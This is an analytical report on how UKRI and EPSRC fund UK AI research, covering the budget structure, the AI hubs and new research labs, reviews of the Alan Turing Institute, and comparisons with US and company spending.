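# Criticisms and evaluations of UKRI and EPSRC funding for AI research

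## How UKRI and EPSRC fund AI research, and who judges them

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), formed in 2018, is the United Kingdom's largest public funder of research. It consists of seven research councils, each responsible for a group of disciplines, together with Research England, which pays block grants to English universities, and Innovate UK, which supports companies. One of the councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), funds most university work on the methods of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the mathematics, algorithms and software that applications rely on. UKRI's budget for 2026–27 is £9.2 billion. A small but fast-growing share goes to AI, and members of Parliament, think tanks and academics have all criticised how UKRI spends that share.

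UKRI is a public body at arm's length from ministers. The ministers of its sponsoring department set its budget and broad priorities and answer for it in Parliament, while UKRI and its councils choose the projects. From 2023 the sponsor was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT, and the sponsor is now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), according to the National Audit Office's *Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade 2025-26* (2026). Responsibility for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), so the ministers who set AI strategy no longer run the department that sponsors the main public funder of AI research. DSIT set UKRI's current budget, which runs to 2030.

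### From the Treasury to the laboratory

UKRI's funding depends on the spending review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years at a time. The 2025 review set aside £86 billion for public research and development over the four financial years from April 2026. DSIT received £58.5 billion of this and allotted £38.6 billion to UKRI.

UKRI's money reaches English universities by two routes, known as dual support. Research England pays quality-related funding, a block grant that depends on a university's results in a periodic national assessment of research. It comes to £8.9 billion over the four years, and each university decides which research to spend it on. The councils award competitive grants for particular projects. Nearly all the argument about AI concerns the competitive grants, partly because nobody can readily say how much of the block grant goes to AI. Speaking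 of the block grant as a whole, UKRI's chief executive, Sir Ian Chapman, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 3 February that to find out how universities had spent it, he would have to ask them all for a detailed and expensive mapping exercise (*Work of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI)*, 2026).

A grant usually covers only part of a project's cost. Universities first calculate the full economic cost, which includes salaries, equipment and a share of buildings, administration and services. Under the rules in UKRI's *Costs you can apply for*, the council pays 80% of that figure, and the university must agree to find the rest. For example, EPSRC's *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, a call for proposals for a new kind of AI centre, allowed a full economic cost of up to £7.5 million for the first 18 months of research. EPSRC offered up to 80% of this, or £6 million, so a consortium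 bidding for the maximum had to find at least £1.5 million itself. EPSRC was willing to fund in full a linked grant of up to £1.9 million for training doctoral students.

Grants generally don't cover the full cost of research, so a university that wins more of them has more to pay from other income. Universities recovered 67% of the full cost of their research in 2023/24, down from 72% in 2016/17, according to Universities UK's *Recovery of full economic costs* (2026). Over the same period, the amount they drew from other income to fill the gap rose from £3.9 billion to £6.2 billion. These figures cover all funders, including charities, so they do not show that UKRI pays only two-thirds. Funders are also not responsible for the whole gap. Some universities choose to subsidise research, and Salmon (2026), in *Universities grasp the nettle of research cost recovery*, also points to inflation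 and to universities that underestimate the cost of their own staff's time. In 2025, UKRI changed its rules on equipment costs and said that by default it would not expect universities to contribute matching funds.

### The four buckets

In December 2025 UKRI stopped announcing an overall settlement for each of its councils, as Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025) reported. Since April 2026 it has divided its budget by purpose into four categories, which it calls buckets. The first three follow priorities that DSIT set for all its research spending, and the fourth pays for things that support the other three.

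| Bucket | Total, 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Where AI appears |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven research | £14.5 billion | Projects that researchers propose; no separate AI figure |
| Strategic government and societal priorities | £8.3 billion | An AI line of £1,133 million |
| Supporting innovative companies | £7.4 billion | An AI line of £452 million |
| Enabling and strengthening UK research and development | £8.4 billion | Talent, institutes and infrastructure; no separate AI figure |

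Chapman based his case for the change partly on AI. He told MPs that when councils received money by discipline, every one of them put some into AI, including the councils for social science and for the arts and humanities, and it was hard to see a coherent programme in the result. The councils' efforts were sometimes misaligned and in the worst cases duplicated one another. UKRI now has a single AI programme with one board and one person responsible for it, Charlotte Deane, who is also the executive chair of EPSRC.

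UKRI says that its new allocations are not directly comparable with earlier budgets, either by sector or by council. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee, objected that MPs could not hold UKRI to account for a change in spending if they had "nothing to compare it with". Chapman conceded that a comparison was possible but said that it would take a great deal of "backwards bookkeeping", because UKRI had never labelled its old grants by purpose. He roughly estimated that half the money had gone to curiosity-driven work and a quarter each to applied research and to companies, much the same as now. The Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), which lobbies for research, had the same difficulty and could not tell whether an early dip in the curiosity-driven bucket was a real cut or the result of moving budget lines. UKRI attributes the dip to moving budget lines. Chapman also said that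 he could identify past grants by subject and recipient, so UKRI could in principle count its old AI grants even if it cannot sort them into buckets.

EPSRC still has one published budget of its own, for applicant-led grants, which fund projects that researchers propose themselves. At £1,170 million over four years, it is the largest such budget of any council, but it covers everything from chemistry to computer science and rises only from £292 million in 2026–27 to £295 million in 2029–30. The AI line in the second bucket rises over the same years from £143 million to £397 million. On these plans, AI funding will grow mainly through programmes built around government priorities, and much less through applicant-led grants.

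### The AI framework and its £1.6 billion

On 19 February 2026 UKRI published its first AI strategy, the AI Research and Innovation Strategic Framework (the AI framework). The £1.6 billion attached to it for 2026 to 2030 was already in the December budget, as the total of two AI lines, and is about 4% of UKRI's planned spending in those years. More than 60% of the money falls in the last two years, with annual funding rising from £244 million in 2026–27 to £524 million in 2029–30. UKRI describes its figures as a guide that it will adjust, so the funding for those later years is less certain.

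The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* (2026) called AI UKRI's "biggest single investment area" for the period. This is true among the ten industrial sectors with their own UKRI budget line, where AI comes just ahead of life sciences at £1,508 million. But the block grants to English universities are more than five times as large.

The announcement came with two qualifications. First, part of the £1.6 billion pays for work that UKRI carries out on DSIT's behalf, and the amount could change as plans settled, so the figure overstates what UKRI and its councils are free to direct. That part may also become harder to trace, because DSIT has closed and its duties have gone to several departments. Second, UKRI spends more on AI elsewhere in its budget, so the figure understates the total. For instance, an applicant-led grant for a new learning algorithm comes from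 the first bucket, and the £750 million for a national supercomputer at Edinburgh has its own budget line. Neither the government nor UKRI quantified either qualification when they announced the sum. The £1.6 billion is therefore best read as the size of two budget lines, and critics and defenders who treat it as all public spending on AI research have weak grounds for doing so.

UKRI sets out six priority areas in the framework:

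- developing the technology itself and its foundations in mathematics, computer science and engineering
- using AI to transform research in other fields
- skills and talent
- innovation and adoption, for economic growth and public benefit
- responsible and trustworthy AI
- data and computing infrastructure

In the first area, UKRI names the kinds of AI in which it thinks Britain can lead, including explainable systems, whose reasoning people can inspect; agentic systems, which carry out tasks with some independence; and edge computing, which runs AI on local devices instead of in distant data centres. Each area has aims for 2031, such as "greater numbers" of leaders who understand both research and commerce. None of the aims has a numerical target, so anyone judging the strategy in 2031 will have to choose how to measure success. The framework also does not divide the £1.6 billion among the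 six areas. The annual plan for 2026–27 does include some numerical targets. In it, UKRI commits to giving at least 90% of the doctoral students it funds access to relevant AI training and to opening at least four new supercomputing services.

### What the money buys

Most AI funding reaches researchers through a few schemes. The sums here come from UKRI's *Artificial intelligence and robotics theme* unless another source is named. Several of the awards predate the framework.

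- The AI hubs are nine research centres, each spread over several universities, that share £80 million from EPSRC.
- The fundamental AI research labs, led by University College London and the University of Oxford, will share up to £60 million to look for new ways of building AI, as UKRI announced in June 2026.
- Turing AI Fellowships support individual researchers whom UKRI wants to attract to British universities or keep there, with £46 million for 30 fellows and a later £20 million for more.
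- Centres for doctoral training teach PhD students in cohorts: UKRI put £100 million into 16 AI centres in 2018 and £117 million into 12 more in 2023, which are to train about 900 students over eight years.
- Responsible AI UK is a £30.7 million consortium, led by the University of Southampton, that works on making AI trustworthy and responsive to society's needs.
- The Alan Turing Institute (the Turing), founded in 2015, is the national institute for data science and AI, and EPSRC, its core funder, recently committed a further £100 million to it.
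- Applicant-led grants are open to AI researchers at any time through EPSRC's standard schemes, provided that most of the work lies within engineering and the physical sciences.

These sums cover different periods and partly overlap in purpose, so adding them up would not give a yearly budget for AI.

### Who judges the funding

Two parliamentary committees have examined UKRI, and both are now called the Science and Technology Committee. One is made up of MPs in the House of Commons. It became the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee after DSIT was created in 2023, and returned to its old name in September 2026. The other is made up of peers in the House of Lords, some of them scientists or former ministers. The two run separate inquiries and publish separate reports, so they are referred to here as "the Commons committee" and "the Lords committee".

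Both committees choose their own inquiries, question ministers and officials in public, and publish recommendations to which the government is expected to reply. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, for example, questioned Peter Kyle, then science secretary, in *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024). Neither committee can change UKRI's budget or overturn a grant, so their influence depends on publicity and the quality of the evidence they collect.

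The Commons committee's formal position has also weakened. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) explained that, with DSIT gone, the committee's official remit covers only the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers. A new Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee leads scrutiny of the department that sponsors UKRI and of that department's associated bodies. The MPs who spent 2026 pressing Chapman for comparable figures therefore no longer have main responsibility for getting them, although they held a September hearing on DSIT's closure, with the effects on UKRI among the expected topics.

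The National Audit Office, which is independent of government, audits departments' accounts and reviews whether they get value for money. UKRI accounted for 64% of the £15.5 billion that DSIT spent in 2025–26, and all three of the main risks in the audit of DSIT concerned UKRI: whether recipients had used grants for their intended purposes, the valuation of UKRI's pensions, and the introduction of a new accounting system. The Public Accounts Committee, a Commons committee that examines whether public money is well spent, takes up the auditors' reports and questions the senior officials responsible. The committee looks at how well a policy is carried out, so it is better placed to judge whether UKRI knows what its spending achieves than which kind of AI should be funded.

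UKRI also appoints panels of outside experts to review what it funds, including the Turing. The panels know the science better than most MPs do, and their advice can directly affect whether an institute's funding continues. But UKRI picks the reviewers and sets their questions, and a panel assessing one institute will seldom ask whether the money should have gone elsewhere.

Between them, these bodies and the think tanks and academics who give evidence to them have made three criticisms. The first is that UKRI and EPSRC spread AI money over so many centres and projects that few can compete with the leading groups abroad. The second is that the total is too small compared with American public spending and technology companies' budgets. The third is that the money arrives too slowly, and after too much paperwork, for such a fast-moving field.

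## Is the money spread too thinly?

Critics who call AI funding fragmented may mean one of three things. A funder can split its budget into awards too small for any team to do much with. Several councils can fund the same subject without a common plan. Or one institution can receive a large sum and divide it among too many projects. UKRI and the bodies it funds have faced all three complaints, and the problems need different remedies. A joint plan between councils, for example, would not stop an institute from running hundreds of projects at once.

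A funder has good reason to back several approaches to AI, because nobody knows which will work best in ten years. Spreading money is deliberate diversification if the funder chooses projects that differ from one another, gives each enough to succeed, and can later move money to those that do well. Awards do little to spread the risk if they overlap or are too small to produce a result, however good the project.

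The argument for concentrating AI funding rests on four premises:

1. Individual awards are small.
2. AI research needs a certain minimum scale to produce important results.
3. The organisations that award and spend the money coordinate badly.
4. Fewer and larger awards would do better.

Someone could accept that the awards are small and still doubt that larger ones would achieve more, so each premise needs its own evidence.

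### How small the awards are

EPSRC has published most of the figures for the nine AI hubs. UKRI's *£100m boost in AI research will propel transformative innovations* gives their total funding as £80 million, an average of about £8.9 million each. The three mathematical hubs probably receive less. EPSRC's call for them, *Mathematical and computational foundations of artificial intelligence*, offered up to £20 million in total, and £6 million to £8 million per hub over five years. That would leave about £60 million, or £10 million each, for the six hubs working on science, engineering and real-world data. If all nine run for five years, the average hub receives about £1.8 million a year.

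Each hub then shares its money among several universities, which Erlangen AI Hub's *EPSRC AI hubs* lists.

| Hub | Led by | Universities | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| INFORMED-AI | Bristol | 4 | Information theory |
| Prob_AI | Lancaster | 6 | Probability and uncertainty |
| Erlangen | Oxford | 6 | Geometry and other mathematical foundations |
| AIchemy | Liverpool and Imperial | 4 | Chemistry |
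| AI4CI | Bristol | 7 | Collective intelligence |
| Gen AI | University College London (UCL) | 8 | Generative models |
| APRIL | Edinburgh | 9 | Electronics and chip design |
| CHAI | Edinburgh | 6 | Cause and effect in healthcare |
| National Edge AI | Newcastle | 12 | Security of AI on local devices |

The nine hubs have 62 places in total, held by 27 universities. An equal split would give each place about £1.3 million over five years, or £260,000 a year, which pays for a small team. Each hub's leading university may well take more, leaving less for its partners. Some universities have places in several hubs, including Imperial in seven and Cambridge in five, so their totals are larger, although the money may go to research groups that have little to do with one another.

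EPSRC wanted much of this breadth. It asked bidders for the mathematical hubs to show how they would work with people across the UK, and it expected each hub to combine several disciplines. It barred them from spending the grant on doctoral students and capped equipment at £400,000, so these hubs could hire researchers and run a network but not build a large computing facility.

The hubs' subjects overlap much less than their membership. Chemistry, chip design and healthcare are different problems, and the three mathematical hubs start from different branches of mathematics. EPSRC left the research questions open in that call because the range of possible work was wide. The hubs therefore look like reasonable diversification by subject. The money is spread thinly because each hub has many partners, and the wish to involve the whole country explains this at least as well as a wish to spread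 scientific risk.

Like Britain, the United States funds many AI centres. In May 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced $140 million for seven new AI institutes, which brought its total to 25. Each new institute received about $20 million, or some £16 million at the time, nearly twice as much as the average British hub. The comparison supports the claim that British awards are small, but it gives little support to the claim that a serious funder must put its money into one or two places.

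### Does AI research need a minimum scale?

Whether the money is spread too thinly depends on the research. Training a model to compete with those of the largest companies takes far more computing power than any hub could buy, whereas a few mathematicians can make progress on why existing methods work. Jakob Foerster of the University of Oxford, quoted in DSIT's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper* (2026), argued that Britain could not win simply by outspending the biggest companies on data and computing, and should look for fundamentally more efficient methods. On that view, a university team does not need a company's budget. However, even a more efficient method needs testing at a reasonable scale before anyone can trust it. Foerster also has an interest in the argument, because he leads one of the two new labs that EPSRC is funding to do this work.

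Researchers can share some of what they need, including computing power. The AI Research Resource is a group of national supercomputers open to universities, companies and public bodies. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes its first stage as a £250 million investment centred on two machines, Dawn at Cambridge and Isambard-AI at Bristol. A team with a small grant can in principle run a large experiment on one of these machines without owning it. The minimum scale for computing therefore applies more to the country than to each award, as long as small teams can get time on the machines.

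Specialist staff are harder to share, and a group with £260,000 a year can't keep a permanent team of software engineers to turn research code into reliable tools. The Turing can, and EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) lists its Research Engineering Group among resources "that no university and few commercial firms could match". This is fairly good evidence that some kinds of AI work benefit from a large organisation, though it concerns engineering support more than new ideas.

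With £80 million, EPSRC could fund nine hubs at £8.9 million each or two labs at £40 million each. If all successes were equally valuable, the two labs would achieve more on average only if each was more than four and a half times as likely to succeed as a hub. That is quite plausible for research that needs a minimum amount of funding, such as training a large model, because a small award might have almost no chance of success. It is much less plausible for mathematical work. The required ratio would be lower if a large lab's successes were also more valuable, and critics who want fewer, larger awards could argue that they are. But these critics need evidence about results, not just evidence that British awards are smaller than foreign ones.

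### Coordination between the councils

Chapman's complaint that every council was funding AI separately is the strongest support for the charge of poor coordination, because he runs UKRI. In the same evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, he called the old arrangement a "federation of the willing". He said decisions went to committees where everyone had a view, nobody knew who was accountable, and members left without deciding anything.

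His admission of duplication is weaker evidence than it first appears. He was talking about UKRI's work in general, with AI, life sciences and national security as examples, and only about "the worst cases". He did not identify two AI projects that duplicated each other or estimate how much money UKRI had wasted. He was also describing a system he had inherited and was replacing, which gave him some reason to dwell on its faults. His evidence establishes that nobody was in charge of AI across the councils, but not how much this harmed research.

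Having several councils fund one subject is not a fault in itself. Chapman's model of a good programme is quantum technology, in which EPSRC, Innovate UK and the Science and Technology Facilities Council, which runs large laboratories, have worked together for ten years. He credited its success to a clear strategy of investing in what Britain does well and leaving the rest. AI also raises questions that engineers can't answer alone, and Chapman told MPs that the social sciences had a strong role in the AI programme.

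UKRI's remedy, the single AI programme under Deane, brings together staff from across the councils, and DSIT had a seat on its board when Chapman spoke. The new structure should make it easier to spot overlapping projects and find out who approved them, but it will not by itself make the programme narrower. Chapman said that Britain should "focus on a few things" and do them really well, but his list of UKRI's AI investments left out very little. It covered new kinds of model, uses in particular industries, help for companies adopting AI, computing infrastructure and skills. Having a single board also means that one mistaken judgement can affect the whole programme. Under the old system, a researcher whose idea one council disliked could perhaps interest another.

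The EPSRC review panel found no agreed account of how the Turing related to other AI bodies, including Responsible AI UK, the government's AI Safety Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. It recommended a clear statement of who does what. EPSRC also connected the Turing rather loosely to the mathematical hubs, although it was funding both. It had told bidders for the hubs that it expected them to develop links with the Turing but would not require it.

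### Two labs in place of one

The fundamental AI research labs are UKRI's most practical response to the criticism that it spreads money too thinly. When EPSRC invited bids in early 2026, it planned to make a single award and said it wanted to build "a critical mass of world leading activity". If the winner passed a review, it would receive up to £32 million on top of its initial research and training grants, bringing the total to about £40 million over six years. EPSRC also guaranteed 2 million hours a year on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, equivalent to about 230 GPUs running continuously.

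In June 2026 UKRI chose two labs instead, and raised the maximum total funding to £60 million. UCL leads the Science of Fundamental AI Research (SOFAIR) Lab, which will design open-source systems that run on widely available hardware. Oxford leads the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery (BOLD) Lab, which will work on new learning algorithms, AI that works alongside people, and robots. Ntumba's *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD* puts BOLD's share at £30 million, which implies an equal split. The most any one lab could receive fell by a quarter, even though the scheme's budget rose by half.

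| | Nine AI hubs | Two research labs |
|---|---|---|
| Total from EPSRC | £80 million | Up to £60 million |
| Average per centre | £8.9 million | Up to £30 million |
| Average per centre per year | £1.8 million | Up to £5 million |
| University places | 62 | 7 |
| Average per place per year | £0.26 million | Up to £1.4 million |

(The yearly figures for the hubs assume that all nine last five years.)

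The labs concentrate funding more than the hubs do. A lab can receive nearly three times as much a year as an average hub, and more than five times as much for each university in it. Only five universities take part, and Oxford and UCL are in both labs. BOLD plans to recruit 12 fellows and 18 PhD students in its first phase, according to the University of Oxford, which would give it a sizeable group working on related problems.

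Splitting £60 million between two labs is a partial retreat from EPSRC's own plan, which was to create critical mass with £40 million. UKRI said the change reflected the "significant opportunity" it had found, and the labs' distinct approaches are a reasonable argument for funding both. But UKRI's announcement did not explain why £30 million per lab would also be enough. The labs may not receive the full sum either. Each starts with about £8 million, and the remaining £44 million or so depends on an assessment that UKRI scheduled for autumn 2026. EPSRC's original timetable put the result at the start of February 2027. The assessment is useful because it lets UKRI move money towards the stronger lab, which would be harder if it had committed everything at the start.

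The labs, which concentrate funding more, also add to the existing schemes without replacing them. Gen AI Hub's *David Barber to lead national research lab to make AI more accessible* noted that Barber, who leads SOFAIR, also directs one of the nine hubs. That may help the two centres coordinate, but it leaves one researcher running two large programmes. UKRI has also kept funding a wide range of individuals, and in October 2026 it announced 20 more Turing AI Fellows, working on subjects from personalised medicine to nuclear safety.

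### The Turing as a test of concentration

Britain had already tried putting AI money into a national institute, the Alan Turing Institute. By the 2024 review, the Turing was receiving £15 million a year in core funding from EPSRC, plus money from other sources, and had worked on several hundred projects in five years. The EPSRC panel saw strong evidence of high-quality research. One example was Project Bluebird, in which the Turing and the air traffic service NATS developed an AI system that controlled a section of airspace in live trials.

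The panel was less sure that all this work needed a national institute. Some academics told it that a single university could have carried out the Turing's programmes, and that the institute competed with universities for grants. Others disagreed. The panel concluded that some programmes added something universities could not easily provide and others did not. The money had therefore gone to one organisation without being focused on a few problems, and some of the duplication that a national institute should prevent still occurred.

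Much of the blame fell on how the Turing's founders had set it up. Every member of its board could veto decisions, which made change slow, and the founding universities kept their influence after they had stopped providing core funding. EPSRC had made matters worse by awarding core funding one year at a time, which made it seriously risky for the institute to plan long programmes. The panel struggled to work out from the Turing's documents how it had spent its core funding. UKRI's auditors gave only "limited assurance" on the institute's grant spending, partly because staff had not filled in timesheets consistently.

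The panel still recommended at least five more years of funding, at no less than £15 million a year, on four conditions: new governance, a clearer strategy, a plan for carrying it out and a five-year financial plan. It also warned UKRI not to reuse the original set-up, at the Turing or elsewhere, without understanding the consequences. Jean Innes, then the Turing's chief executive, replied that the institute had already rewritten much of its constitution. In 2024 UKRI agreed to provide £100 million over five years, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute 'not yet satisfactory'*. That averages £20 million a year, a third more than the panel's minimum.

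In July 2025 the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, called for the Alan Turing Institute to have an entirely new board and a chief executive with defence experience, as reported in UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ground up says think tank* (2025). Ben Johnson, who co-wrote the think tank's report, said that the institute had "failed to deliver". But the think tank wanted to rebuild the national institute and did not propose sharing its money among universities. It objected to who ran the Turing and for what purpose, so its criticism counts more against this institute than against concentrating funding.

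A few weeks earlier, Peter Kyle, the science secretary, had written to the Turing saying defence and national security should become a core part of its work. In its reply, reported in Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025), the Turing agreed to do more on defence but said it would continue its environmental and health research where this served the government's missions and its private funders. It also said it would concentrate on science that companies or single universities could not or would not do. This addressed the criticism that it duplicated work done elsewhere, but did not commit it to one subject. That September, Lord Vallance, the science minister, was still asking for a move away from "a broad portfolio of projects", in a written answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025). A month later the Turing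 announced new missions that included protecting infrastructure from cyberattacks and forecasting environmental change, according to Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025).

In April 2026 a panel appointed by UKRI judged that this was not enough. The summary in UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* again acknowledged scientific excellence, but called overall strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". The headline of UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute deemed ‘unsatisfactory’ in review* (2026) made the verdict sound broader than it was, because the panel had not found the science poor. The panel recommended a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence. It also wanted the Turing to bring back outside scientific advice and agree with EPSRC on how to measure value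 for money. The funder and the institute evidently still had no agreed measure two years into a £100 million award, and EPSRC shares responsibility for that.

Supporters of concentrating funding can fairly say that the Turing was a poor test of their idea, because its board could block decisions, its core funding came a year at a time, and it took on far too many projects. Its record shows that a large award to one institution can end up as thinly spread as many small awards, and that the funder may take years to correct this. But one institute with an unusual constitution is weak evidence either way, and a well-run institute with a narrow purpose might not fail.

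The Turing's new mission may be a fairer test of that narrower model, though more in defence and security than in fundamental AI. UKRI asked for a plan by September 2026, to be followed by an independent assessment. On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that reviewers had found "positive progress" on value for money and thought the institute was on the right trajectory. That is a better verdict than April's, but the institute could be making progress without yet offering satisfactory value for money.

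## Is the budget large enough, and what return does it show?

Critics who call UKRI's AI budget too small may be comparing it with US government spending on AI research, with AI companies' spending, or with what Britain would need to achieve its own aims. The choice of comparison can change whether the budget looks reasonable or far too small. UKRI's £1.6 billion for 2026 to 2030 averages £400 million a year, or about $520 million at $1.30 to the pound.

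### American public spending

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* put US federal spending on AI research and development at $1.8 billion in the 2023 financial year, excluding classified defence and intelligence work. That is about three and a half times what UKRI plans to spend in an average year. But the US economy is nearly eight times as large as Britain's, so UKRI plans to spend about twice as much relative to national income.

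The comparison is rough because the American figure is three years old, predates the 2025 change of administration, and excludes classified work. The British figure also includes £452 million to help companies innovate. If it included only UKRI's AI line for strategic priorities, £143 million in 2026–27, the American figure would be nearly ten times as large, and Britain would be spending slightly less than America relative to its size.

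These numbers make it hard to argue that the British government neglects AI relative to its means. But a critic can fairly reply that for research that needs a minimum scale, total spending matters more than the share of national income, because a large experiment costs about as much in Manchester as in California.

### AI companies' spending

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Together, these figures imply costs of about $21 billion, or some $230 million a day. At that rate, OpenAI would spend the equivalent of UKRI's average annual AI budget in a little over two days and the whole four-year budget in about nine.

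This overstates the gap in research. OpenAI's costs include sales, administration and the computing power needed to run its models for customers. UKRI has no such customers, and it pays only part of the cost of most projects it supports, while universities cover the rest. However, companies usually leave some expenses out of an adjusted loss, so OpenAI's full costs may be higher than $21 billion.

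The reported totals do not separate research from other costs. Even if research took only a tenth of the costs, OpenAI would have spent about $2.1 billion on it in the quarter, 16 times UKRI's quarterly average. If UKRI doubled its AI budget, OpenAI's research spending would still be about eight times as large. Matching all of OpenAI's costs for a year would take about £64 billion, more than the £58.5 billion DSIT received for all research and development over four years.

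The comparison is good evidence that British universities cannot compete with the largest companies at training the largest models, but it is little help in deciding how much funding UKRI should have, because no realistic increase would close the gap.

### What Britain's own aims require

Ministers want Britain to be one of the world's top three places for starting and growing technology companies by 2035. They have also promised "sovereign capabilities" in AI and other technologies. Pinsent Masons' *Tech sovereignty* explained that they have declined, on national security grounds, to list these capabilities. The cost depends heavily on what ministers mean by the term. Building domestic models to rival OpenAI's would need a budget on something like OpenAI's scale, far more than a country needs for skilled researchers and secure computing power.

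In *Science diplomacy* (2026), published in July, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government for an overarching plan for technology sovereignty, including realistic ambitions for AI. Sir Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had argued that publishing a list of technologies needing investment would reveal Britain's weaknesses to hostile states. The committee replied that Russia and China would learn little from such a list, while British companies badly needed it, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). It said ministers could, if necessary, share the details in confidence with Parliament's intelligence and security committee.

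The committee's main example was an American decision to cut foreigners off from Anthropic's most powerful models. Onwurah told the Commons that this proved "there is actually a kill switch", according to Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026). Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the models were available again from 1 July. The interruption was short, but it is fair evidence that a decision in Washington can cut off British users.

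It is weaker evidence that UKRI needs more money. The committee's study of science diplomacy had focused on health, quantum technology and space rather than AI. Onwurah said the report called for "greater investment" but did not give MPs a figure. The government could also reduce the risk she described by buying computing capacity, ordering from British companies or making agreements with allies, none of which requires a research grant.

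The government's AI sovereignty plan, examined in SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*, puts the cost of part of the ambition at £1.1 billion. The argument continued, and in October *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan* (Daws, 2026) reported a warning from the government's own science advisers that without urgent action Britain risked becoming "a high-value AI customer".

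Ministers have been most specific about computing power. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Investment in research infrastructure* (2026), Emran Mian, then DSIT's most senior official, described plans to spend over £1 billion on the AI Research Resource in this spending review period. He said officials would once have bought the fastest chips, probably from one or two American companies, but now want a system that accepts several kinds of chip, so that British designers can win a first large customer. When it opened its inquiry, the committee noted that the National Audit Office had found UKRI and DSIT too slow to replace the country's supercomputers. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from poor planning, which a bigger budget would not necessarily have prevented.

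### UKRI's case for spending less and choosing well

Chapman answers that UKRI should pick its fields carefully. He told the Lords Science and Technology Committee in July that, before investing, UKRI asks whether Britain has "a right to win", whether British industry can use the results, and whether the country is already too late (*UK Research and Innovation*, 2026). Applied to AI, these tests count against trying to build a British OpenAI. They favour work like that of the two new labs, which are working on AI that needs less computing power.

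Funding selectively saves money only if UKRI gives up some areas of research, and so far it has given up little in AI. Some experienced people doubt that it should. Sir David Grant, who reviewed UKRI for the government in 2022, told MPs that Britain had benefited from breadth "rather than putting all our eggs in one basket" (Public Accounts Committee, *UK Research and Innovation*, 2025).

Chapman also told the Lords committee that UKRI should stop arguing only about how to divide its £9 billion and find private co-investors to increase the total. This would help if those investors would not have spent the money anyway. UKRI put private investment in British research and innovation at £46.7 billion in 2024, but a single year's total cannot show how much UKRI's money added. The Public Accounts Committee found that UKRI lacked the targets and the figures over time to know whether it was making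 enough progress in raising private investment, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI needs targets on start-ups and private R&D spending, say MPs* (2025).

Another defence is that British researchers achieve a lot with what they have. Chapman told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in February that Britain's research base was, "per capita pound for pound", the best in its class. Onwurah gave this some support in a statement to the Commons, saying that Britain has less than 1% of the world's population but produces 6% of its research publications and receives a twelfth of citations. The average British paper therefore attracts about 40% more citations than the world average. These figures are evidence that British research is good, but they cover every subject and leave out costs, so they do not show how much a pound spent on AI produces.

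### The 8:1 ratio

The government's best-known estimate is that each pound spent on public research and development produces benefits worth about £8. In July, Lord Stern, an economist and former head of the Government Economic Service, questioned Chapman about this estimate and noted that other economists express the return as a yearly rate of about 40%. The two estimates may be compatible, since a pound that yielded 40p a year would produce £8 over 20 years if later benefits are not discounted.

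Stern then asked why, if the Treasury believed the ratio, the country was not spending far more on research. One possible answer is that the Treasury does not believe it. Another is that the ratio is right on average but a poor guide to the return on extra spending, because funders may already have backed the best projects. The average also doesn't show which subjects produce the returns. If half the money returned 15:1 and the other half 1:1, the average would still be 8:1, and AI could be in either half.

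Stern asked whether UKRI had separate ratios for different kinds of research and used them to divide its budget. Chapman said that UKRI calculates them for larger programmes, such as the £1 billion for quantum technology, but not for everything. He doubted that it should try to calculate them for discovery research, where staff could spend a lot of time on numbers they had little confidence in.

That exception is reasonable, but it does not cover the £1.6 billion for AI. This money comes from the budgets for government priorities and innovative companies, and it exceeds the funding for quantum technology. By Chapman's own standard, the large AI programmes should have business cases with their own ratios. He gave the Lords committee no figure for AI, though he agreed to provide more detail on returns. Until UKRI publishes a figure for AI, multiplying £1.6 billion by eight is not a sound way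 to estimate the benefit of its AI spending.

UKRI divides money between industrial sectors largely according to the government's industrial strategy, which favours sectors that ministers expect to grow. This makes UKRI accountable to elected ministers, but it means the division is based on forecasts of where benefits will come from rather than on measured past results.

### Objectives, baselines and evaluations

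In July 2025 the Public Accounts Committee reported that UKRI had no clearly defined objectives to be judged against. UKRI assessed itself on an internal scorecard of 100 metrics, which it shared only with DSIT. Between 2021 and 2024 the government had published 105 policy papers that expected UKRI to contribute, and neither UKRI nor DSIT had ranked the tasks or put them in one list. The MPs recommended six to ten published targets. They also wanted to know whether UKRI's support helped new ventures attract outside investors, according to Lab News' *Parliament’s senior committee claims UKRI lacks accountability* (2025).

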